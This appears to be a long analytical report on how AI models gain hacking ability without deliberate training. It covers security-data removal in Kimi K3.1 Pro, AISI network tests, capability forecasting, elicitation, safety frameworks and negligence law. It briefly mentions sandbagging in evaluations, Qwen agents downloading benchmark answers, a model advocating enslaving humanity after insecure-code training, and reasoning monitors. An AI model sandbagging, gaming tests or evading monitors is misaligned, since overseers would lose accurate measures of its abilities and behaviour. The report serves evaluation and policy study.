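Leaving cyber tasks out of training had even less visible effect on attacks against whole networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of Opus 5 on its simulated company network, The Last Ones. Opus 5 took over the network in eight of ten attempts, and AISI judged its performance similar to that of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 also reached step 22 of 23 on Doing Life, a network with antivirus software and other basic defences. That was one step further than either Mythos model had reached, although Opus 5 completed fewer steps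 on average.

Mythos 5 probably lost its advantage on network attacks because they require different skills from exploit writing. AISI builds these networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to recognise one weakness after another and keep track of what each gives access to, but seldom has to turn an obscure memory error into a new exploit. Any long job at a computer requires similar skills. General training might therefore be enough for many network attacks, while exploit writing benefits more from direct practice or from Mythos 5's other advantages.

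A test from outside AISI gave a different result. On CyScenarioBench, a private test of multi-stage attacks built by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of the challenges and Opus 5 completed 33.7%. Unlike AISI's networks, Irregular's include monitoring that responds to the attacker.

Anthropic gave the public version of Opus 5 nearly the same safeguards as its more capable public model, Fable 5, rather than relying on the omission of hacking from training to make it safe. The safeguards block penetration testing and exploit writing but allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities. If a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so what the company leaves out of training matters much more.

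### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3, the company's July 2026 model, with far more computation used for training after pretraining. Most of the description is about reinforcement learning, which covered hundreds of subjects at once.

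As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the reinforcement learning tasks, which somebody chose and which rewarded the model for security work. Even if Moonshot had only defence in mind, hacking was at least closely related to a skill it was training for.

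For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages but kept the general programming tasks. It measured the effect with its own test of exploit writing, based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual defences switched on, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

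Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed (the released model) | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Few developers have published a comparison like this for a model so close to the best. Most obviously, it shows that a model Moonshot trained without the data could still solve four-fifths of the tasks.

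### How much of the gain disappeared

With its security data, K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. Removing the data cost 9.5 of those points, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 17\%$$

This calculation treats every percentage point as equally valuable, which is questionable near the top of a scale. A model that solves 81% of the tasks cannot gain more than 19 points, and the tasks it still fails are probably the hardest. The removal looks more serious when measured by the failure rate, which it doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

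Statisticians often use log-odds to reduce this problem. If $p$ is the share of tasks a model solves, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. On this scale, the calculation becomes

$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.905}{0.095} - \ln\frac{0.81}{0.19}}{\ln\frac{0.905}{0.095} - \ln\frac{0.333}{0.667}} \approx \frac{2.25 - 1.45}{2.25 + 0.69} \approx 27\%$$

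The rise from 81% to 90.5% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to about 69%, so the removal seems to matter more on this scale than in percentage points.

Other reasonable scales give different results. Moonshot counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that fails 9.5% of tasks would fail about 45.6% of single attempts (the cube root of 0.095) and succeed on about 54.4%.

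| Scale | K3 | Data removed | Data kept | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in three attempts | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 17% |
| Estimated success on one attempt | 12.6% | 42.5% | 54.4% | 28% |
| Log-odds | −0.69 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 27% |
| Odds | 0.50 | 4.26 | 9.53 | 58% |

These scales all use the same three results, and none of them measures hacking skill itself. The percentage of tasks is appropriate for estimating how many of these particular flaws an attacker could exploit. Log-odds are a better guide to how two models might compare on harder tasks, but only if difficulty affects both models in a similar way. The odds make the removal look most effective because they grow without limit as a score approaches 100%.

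### Perhaps only two tasks

The choice of scale may matter less than the size of the test. The four published scores of 33.3%, 81.0%, 85.7% and 90.5% correspond to 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the test had hundreds of tasks. Most likely it had 21, and the removal changed the score by two tasks.

A difference of two tasks is too small to support any precise estimate. If the removal had no effect and both versions of K3.1 Pro had the same 86% chance of solving each task, their scores would still differ by two or more tasks about half the time. That figure would be somewhat lower if some tasks were easy for both versions and others hard for both, but chance would remain a good explanation for the gap.

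By contrast, the improvement over K3 is too large to be explained by chance. If there were 21 tasks, K3 solved 7 and the released model solved 17. Moonshot's test is therefore good evidence that K3.1 Pro became much better at writing exploits without the security data, but it doesn't reliably show how much better the model would have become with that data.

### Other reasons the skill may have survived

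Even with thousands of tasks, the comparison could not show how much of the skill came from shared representations, because K3 and the released K3.1 Pro differed in both their data and their amount of reinforcement learning. To separate these influences, Moonshot would need a fourth model with K3's smaller amount of reinforcement learning and no security data. It could then test whether security data matters more with a lot of reinforcement learning or a little, instead of assigning each a share of a gain they may have produced together.

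Moonshot also removed the material late, from mid-training and reinforcement learning, when K3 had already been through pretraining and could solve a third of the tasks. Its pretraining data must have included a good deal of public material about security, and more reinforcement learning may have helped the model use what it had learned from it. In that case, the skill survived because of incidental data and needed little transfer from other subjects.

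K3's score may also be misleadingly low. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain K3's weak results at exploitation. If K3 learned from models that refuse to write exploits, it may have missed practice that a model of its general ability would normally get. Some of K3.1 Pro's apparent gain would then be catching up.

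Deciding what counts as security data is also hard. A filter can find a tutorial on breaking into servers, but a program that crashes on unusually long input may appear in an ordinary bug report that never mentions security. A model that learns to reproduce and fix the crash practises much of what an attacker does. If Moonshot kept tasks like this, it was right to call them general programming, and they may be where the shared skill comes from. But an outsider could just as reasonably call them security tasks that the filter missed. Unless Moonshot says where it drew the line, readers can't use the experiment to tell transfer from imperfect filtering.

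The company Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found a pattern that gives some support to the explanation based on working habits. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports these scores:

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks through typed commands (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 13% | 67% |
| Tasks based on software vulnerabilities (CyberGym-E2E-AA) | 58% | 95% |
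| Combined security score (Cyber Index) | 41% | 64% |
| Difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 47% | 52% |
| Physics problems (CritPt) | 23% | 25% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 59% | 61% |

K3.1 Pro improved most at tasks that required it to issue commands, read the results and try again. It improved only a little at answering hard questions. Percentages on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. A model would show this pattern if it had mainly learned to plan and persist, or if it had learned more about operating a computer. The improvement in security looks like part of a broader improvement in agent work, but this doesn't show that shared representations of vulnerabilities contributed to it.

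### Tests of the released model

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the limits of what models can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI has since tested the released model's capabilities.

K3 had performed well below the best models. NIST, the American standards agency, published a joint evaluation in which K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 did not write a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. It scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, so that test must have been considerably easier.

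K3.1 Pro did much better in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI gave both models the same agent software and hacking tools and kept them off the internet. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing.

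Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | one success | no success |
| Zero Energy | no success | no success |

The differences between the two models are too small to show that Kimi is the better hacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy, so Kimi was still behind the best closed models. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

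Test conditions also affect such scores. As of July, AISI had seen no model complete Doing Life, and Mythos 5's best attempt had ended at step 21 of 23. In December, Mythos 5 completed it twice. AISI may have changed the network, the agent software or the amount of compute, so the July results for Opus 5 and the December results for Kimi are not directly comparable.

These tests show that the released model is a capable attacker, which matters more to a potential victim than how much removing the security data weakened it. They show little about the effect of the removal, because AISI did not test the version of K3.1 Pro trained with that data. They also measured network attacks, the kind of hacking at which Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 without deliberate security training. Kimi may be further behind at writing exploits. Testing it on ExploitBench would show whether its skills are uneven in the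 same way as Opus 5's.

### Withholding facts and withholding skills

Data removal has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to check the documents that contained them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

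The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, as measured by test questions, but were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps, but this worked far less well than it did on models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

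Open models need this sort of resistance because anyone can train them further. If the full version of K3.1 Pro solves only two more tasks than the released one, an attacker might recover the difference with a modest amount of security data. Moonshot's three scores don't measure how much data that would take.

The results may differ because facts are easier to withhold than skills. A model that never reads which animals a particular virus infects usually cannot work it out from facts about other viruses. If only a few documents contain that fact, a good filter can remove nearly all of them. Writing an exploit relies largely on ordinary programming skills, and nobody could filter those out and still have a useful programming model.

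The skill of translation also fits this account. Removing translated sentences from PaLM's training data harmed a small model much more than a larger one. If this holds more generally, filtering will become less effective against skills as models grow, because larger models can learn more from the remaining data.

But the two cases differ in too many other ways to prove the point. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before pretraining, while Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the biology models. The biology questions tested what the models remembered, whereas Moonshot supplied the source code and a hint, so its model could find out much of what it needed during the test. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing biological information in the prompt, the filtered models were able to use it, and an attacker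 could find such information with a search engine and supply it in the same way.

The distinction between facts and skills is also blurry. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory skill that test questions do not measure, and writing an exploit sometimes depends on an obscure fact about one version of one program. A fairer comparison would stay within a single subject. Researchers could remove security texts before pretraining, keep ordinary code, and test the resulting model on both its knowledge of known vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit unfamiliar programs. If its factual score fell sharply while its exploit writing declined only slightly, the difference would have to come from what the tests require, since the model, the filter and the subject would be the same.

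## Forecasts and tests: what a developer can know in advance

A developer that leaves hacking out of a model's training still has to find out how well the model hacks. It can try to predict the skill before paying to train a large model, or it can train the model and test it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can predict a model's overall performance but not its particular skills. They can calculate loss, a model's average error at predicting text, in advance because it falls regularly as they add parameters, data and computation. A single skill contributes very little to that average, so it can change abruptly while the average falls smoothly, much as one day's weather is harder to predict than a season's. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly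 less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the smaller models' results. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the problem. Their suspicion proved wrong when Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but used about eight times as much computation, did better than guessing.

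### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a mistake at one step makes no difference to the others. The chance of completing the whole task is $p^n$. For a task with ten steps, that gives:

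| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing a ten-step task rises from about 11% to about 60%. If each step is one token, which the model gets right with probability $p$, the loss on it is $-\ln p$, so the chance of getting all $n$ steps right is $e^{-n \times \text{loss}}$. A loss that falls smoothly and predictably can therefore produce a score that stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

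Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half the steps right completes about one task in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 tasks, the same as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved steadily with size. When they added questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BigBench appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

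As they acknowledge, the calculation is weakened by the fact that mistakes are not really independent. If mistakes always came together, a model with an 80% chance at each step would complete 80% of the tasks, not 11%. Agents can also correct their mistakes, so the formula is a poor guide to the exact score on a long hacking task.

A sudden jump in capability can still be dangerous even if a different score would show gradual improvement. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the outcome people care about is often all-or-nothing. A browser exploit with nine of its ten steps correct still fails. Someone who wants to know when models will write working exploits has to forecast the jump in that all-or-nothing outcome, even if another measure rises gradually.

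Some jumps also remain when researchers change the score. Schaeffer and colleagues had made several disappear by using the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gave each possible answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two large sets of exam questions, models did no better than guessing even by the Brier score until their loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues saw a similar pattern on two tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains when researchers change the score, the prompt and the subset of questions, and if they can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

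Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer still needs an accurate forecast of $p$. Suppose the developer predicts 93% and the true figure is 95%. For a task with ten steps, it will expect a score of 48% and get 60%. With 100 steps, the true score will be more than eight times the forecast.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

A year later, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found another obstacle, this time in multiple-choice tests. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a question. The scoring program compares only the probabilities of the listed answers, and marks the model right if the correct answer has the highest.

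Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and the only wrong option 0.5%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 3% and the wrong one 4%, so it gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the correct answer has tripled, as a scaling law might have predicted.

The researchers examined five families of models on 12 benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability closely followed the amount of training computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when they measured that probability relative to the other options, and it was lower still when they scored answers as simply right or wrong. The Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the wrong answers. To predict results on such a test, developers would have to predict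 how much probability a larger model will assign to each wrong answer.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work in which performance scaled reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. They are more hopeful about predicting loss, and found that a scaling law holds even for models with 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. Trying 16 combinations of settings at each model size was not enough to estimate the law reliably, but trying 256 gave an accurate estimate. Some disappointing forecasts may therefore come from badly tuned small models.

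They also rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same skills, which would let a developer recognise that two models are equally capable without knowing what either can do. This relationship holds only if the pretraining data stays the same. A developer that changes its data mix for the next model, as most do, cannot assume that equal loss means equal skill at hacking. Reinforcement learning will change the skills again.

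### Fine-tuning a small model to predict a larger one

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast skills that current models do not show. Fine-tuning on a task lets a weaker model succeed at it, and fine-tuning on more examples lets a still weaker model succeed. They measured how the ability a model needs changes with the number of examples, hoping to work out how good a model would have to be to succeed with only the few examples in its prompt.

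Suppose, for illustration, that a skill first appears at a loss of 2.2 in models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, at 2.1 with 1,000 examples and at 2.0 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the loss at which the skill appears falls by 0.1. Three more such reductions leave about four examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, so the skill should appear without fine-tuning at a loss of about 1.7. The developer can then use a scaling law to estimate how much computation it would take to reach that loss.

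The researchers allowed for a less regular pattern by fitting two formulas together:

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\, 0) + B \qquad E = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $E$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and $B$ is the score before that point. The researchers chose the values of the other letters to fit the results.

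The researchers fitted the formulas to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method worked on all four tests they tried, though it could predict some results earlier than others. It could predict success on exam questions and school mathematics problems from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to succeed. For grammar and commonsense questions, it needed models trained with about half.

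According to Kearns, the computation used to train language models grew tenfold every 1.2 years. At that rate, Snell and colleagues' method would give four to nine months' warning. They acknowledge that this is far short of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models trained with a thousandth of the computation. However, those forecasts concerned skills the small models already had.

The approach is still a long way from predicting hacking in a frontier model. The largest model in the check had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers compared different formulas on the same four tests, which may make the one they chose look better than it is. They also forecast when models would become able to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They expected the skill to appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250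 to 500 billion), but had no larger Llama 2 to test this on. They warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. Most importantly for untargeted skills, somebody has to choose the task and collect training examples before the forecast can begin.

### The same training can give different skills

Before training starts, a program fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines those random numbers and the order of the data, and changing the seed can affect whether the model learns a skill.

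In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on numbers longer than any in their training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, one of models that succeeded and one of models that failed. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, although a single series of increasingly large models could show a sudden jump.

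Suppose 30% of small models and 70% of larger ones learn a skill, and a developer trains one of each. There is a 49% chance that only the larger model has the skill, which would look like emergence. There is also a 9% chance that only the smaller one has it, and the developer might then conclude that size does harm. In the remaining cases the two models agree, and the developer sees no effect of size.

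Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen models, replaced some of their final parts with random numbers, and trained 80 versions on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the half-billion-parameter models again split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models all did about as well as guessing or better. The split remained when they used a continuous score. But the failing models scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the main difference was whether a model had relearned to give its answer in the right form.

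Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside models trained from scratch. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size with ten random seeds. The tasks were simple, such as completing the second copy of a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned this task. All the models with 160 million parameters or more did, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

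When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced this to attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw on. The researchers put the patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had most of what it needed and failed mainly because a few heads were drawing on the wrong tokens.

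These experiments suggest that a forecast like "a model this size will have this skill" is too definite, and that a careful forecast would give a probability instead. Developers can't easily estimate that probability for a frontier model because they usually train it only once and it can be far larger than the models in the study. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model tested. Luck mattered less as the models grew, at least for these simple tasks, but Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether it still matters for harder skills in larger models.

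### Forecasting one skill during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the formation of one attention head to predict when induction would appear. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" comes up again, induction predicts "Lovelace". Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that this takes at least two heads working together. One is a previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it, and the other uses that link to find what followed the same token last time.

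Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head formed about 975 steps earlier, and models in which it formed sooner almost always learned induction sooner (a correlation of 0.977). The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps in advance.

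Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 of the models, then predicted a window of about 300 steps for each of the other 15. All of them learned induction within their predicted windows. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models. It was right for all ten models with wider networks and for nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful for something else. The head then formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, and each one set off a false alarm. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the head removed the false alarms. Changing the training settings also changed the amount of notice, but the proportion stayed fairly stable:

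$$t_{\text{skill}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{warning}}$$

If the warning comes at step 5,000, the skill should appear around step 5,950. This version of the rule was right for all five models in a further test.

Howe was impressively disciplined in counting false alarms and reporting the failures. The prediction itself was fairly easy, because always guessing the middle of the original range would never have been wrong by more than 16%. All the models ran on one gaming graphics card. Earlier researchers had already worked out which internal mechanism comes before induction, but nobody has identified a comparable warning sign for writing exploits. To measure false alarms, Howe also needed models that could not learn the skill, and no frontier developer has published a collection of those.

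### What a failed test means

Because forecasts are so limited, developers depend heavily on testing the finished model. If the model writes a working exploit, and testers confirm that it did not cheat or reproduce a published answer from memory, they have proof that it can write exploits, at least with the tools and instructions it had.

A model's failure at a task in testing proves much less than a success would. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a particular exploit on each attempt. Testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

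More attempts will not help if the testers' prompts or tools are poor. A short phrase brought out GPT-3's reasoning two years after its release, and a small library of helper code brought out Claude Sonnet 4.6's skill in an unfamiliar programming language. Testers can't know how much more skill a better method would reveal. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities lists sandbagging as a subject for research.

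Fine-tuning is one of the strongest ways to bring out a hidden skill, but its results are hard to interpret. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or makes that ability develop sooner. The difference hardly matters for a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune it. The developer of a closed model, however, has to decide whether a skill that appeared only after fine-tuning counts as something the released model can do.

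Better elicitation cannot help with a skill that nobody has thought to test, because someone first has to come up with a task and a way of recognising success. Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until a user happens to provide the right input. They tried language models as recommendation systems, a use that researchers had seldom studied, and found that larger models did better. They also describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that used a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that they could get it to discuss almost anything, so they had access to far more of the model's abilities than the game's makers had intended.

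### What developers' safety frameworks do

Anthropic published a framework for testing and controlling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks deal with uncertainty mainly by testing often and leaving room for error.

According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is the right way to read a failed test, and it means a developer should leave a safety margin by acting before the measured skill reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI did something like this in June 2025, when, by its own account, it began strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology.

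Nobody knows how large a margin should be. The helper code improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score more than fivefold, and Anthropic's models went from two successful Firefox exploits to 181 in one generation. A margin large enough to cover both jumps would require expensive safeguards on many models that would turn out not to need them.

OpenAI also combines automated tests, which it can run often, with occasional detailed investigations. One good reason for frequent tests, given in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, is that better reasoning methods can improve a model without a major new training run. A test result from the original release may then be out of date, even though the model has the same name. The framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High level, and during development for those that reach the higher "Critical" level. A developer therefore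 can't wait until training ends to check for Critical capabilities.

For its Astra model, OpenAI monitors the agent's written reasoning during training, testing and use. The monitors check for risky actions and can alert the security team, which can stop the agent. This could catch behaviour that nobody has written a test for, as long as the behaviour shows in the reasoning and a monitor flags it as risky.

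The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. The current version (2026) has regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*, the reports come every three to six months, and Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Reporting on the overall risk avoids relying on a single pass-or-fail result. But a regular schedule would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic's staff were using an early Mythos Preview before the company had published its results on Opus 4.6's two exploits.

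The frameworks also focus on a short list of dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms. A high threshold helps a company focus where a mistake would be worst, but it does not help the company discover new kinds of skill.

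### Using transfer to decide what to test

Developers can use transfer to decide which tests to write by asking what else requires the same steps as the skills they are training. If they train a model to repair vulnerabilities, they should test whether it can write exploits. If they train it to do long tasks through typed commands, they should test whether it can break into a network, even if security never comes up in training.

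A developer can make such a list without knowing whether shared representations, incidental data or general working habits cause the improvement. Any of the three would be a good reason to test a model trained heavily on programming for hacking skills. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next, since removing security texts will achieve little if the skill comes mainly from working habits such as persistence.

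Benchmark scores can suggest further candidates. Kearns estimated a few underlying capabilities from many models' results and used them to predict scores on tasks left out of the calculation, with smaller errors than an earlier method. Larger models are better at most things, so two scores may rise together even if training on one task doesn't improve the other. Kearns dealt with this by treating size separately from capability, but a developer would still have to train on one task and measure the other to establish transfer.

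Once a developer has identified a candidate skill, it could use Snell and colleagues' method to estimate when the skill will appear. For exploit writing, this would mean fine-tuning smaller models to be better hackers, which calls for tight security. The developer could also test the skill before and after each stage of training, using problems hard enough that the next model won't solve nearly all of them. It should check for losses as well as gains, because training one skill can weaken a related one. The same mathematics training improved one model's use of tools and damaged another's.

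Developers would never think to test for some effects. A developer that trained a model on insecure code might test its hacking ability, but would have had little reason to check whether it would advocate enslaving humanity. To find behaviour like that, people have to look at what a model does outside targeted tests, which is how the Qwen Team caught its agents downloading the answers.

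## When the law treats an unplanned capability as foreseeable

A developer may be liable for harm caused by a skill it never thought to test for. In a negligence claim, courts usually ask whether a careful developer would have expected that general kind of harm and taken precautions. EU rules go further and require developers of the most advanced models to look for certain dangerous skills, whether or not anyone expected them. Courts and regulators seldom ask whether the developer wanted the model to have the skill.

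### The general kind of harm

In American law, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of harm for which the defendant is responsible. Each state has its own version of these rules, and the most influential summary is the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts are free to reject it, and while Iowa's highest court adopted its approach to the duty of care, Arizona's did not. The volume on accidents covers personal injury, property damage and emotional harm. People who have only lost money usually find it much harder to recover anything for negligence, which matters here because hacking costs people money far more often than it injures them.

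Steenson (2023) explains that under the Third Restatement, foreseeability helps decide whether the defendant breached a duty but plays no part in whether the defendant owed one. Section 29, which Reynolds and Scales (2010) quote in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, separately limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", or legally wrongful. If someone hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks another child's toe, the rule excludes the injury because the danger of handing over the gun was that somebody would get shot. Similarly, a developer that carelessly failed to test a model for hacking would not be liable on that ground if the model recommended a poisonous mushroom.

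*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980, is a leading case on unexpected accidents. A contractor had dug up a street and put only a wooden barricade in front of the site. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed through the barricade and hit a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel and caught fire. Although nobody could have predicted this sequence of events, the court held that the contractor could be liable because the general risk, that a car would enter a badly protected site and hurt someone, was foreseeable.

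By the same reasoning, a developer does not need to foresee which vulnerability its model will exploit, or in which month. But foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. It is nearly always foreseeable that somebody will misuse the model, but hardly ever that the model will combine two browser bugs in a new way. Section 29 gives some guidance by requiring the court to start from the risk that made the developer's conduct careless. In a 2014 case excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court said that such rules exclude results so loosely connected to the conduct that they are "mere fortuity".

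Even a foreseeable harm leads to liability only if the developer should have done more to prevent it. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss. The Third Restatement weighs the same three factors, though courts rarely put numbers on them.

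### Knowing and should have known

A developer has actual knowledge of a skill if its staff have seen the model use it, for instance in an internal test. It has constructive knowledge if a reasonably careful developer in its position would have known about it. Either can be enough for negligence. Actual knowledge can also expose the developer to punitive damages, which courts generally reserve for conduct worse than carelessness.

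A court can consider what a developer would have learned from published research, rivals' results and ordinary tests, as well as what it actually knew. This standard, called constructive knowledge, removes most of the protection a developer could otherwise gain by not testing. For example, when Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general progress in coding, every other company that trains coding models had reason to check its own models.

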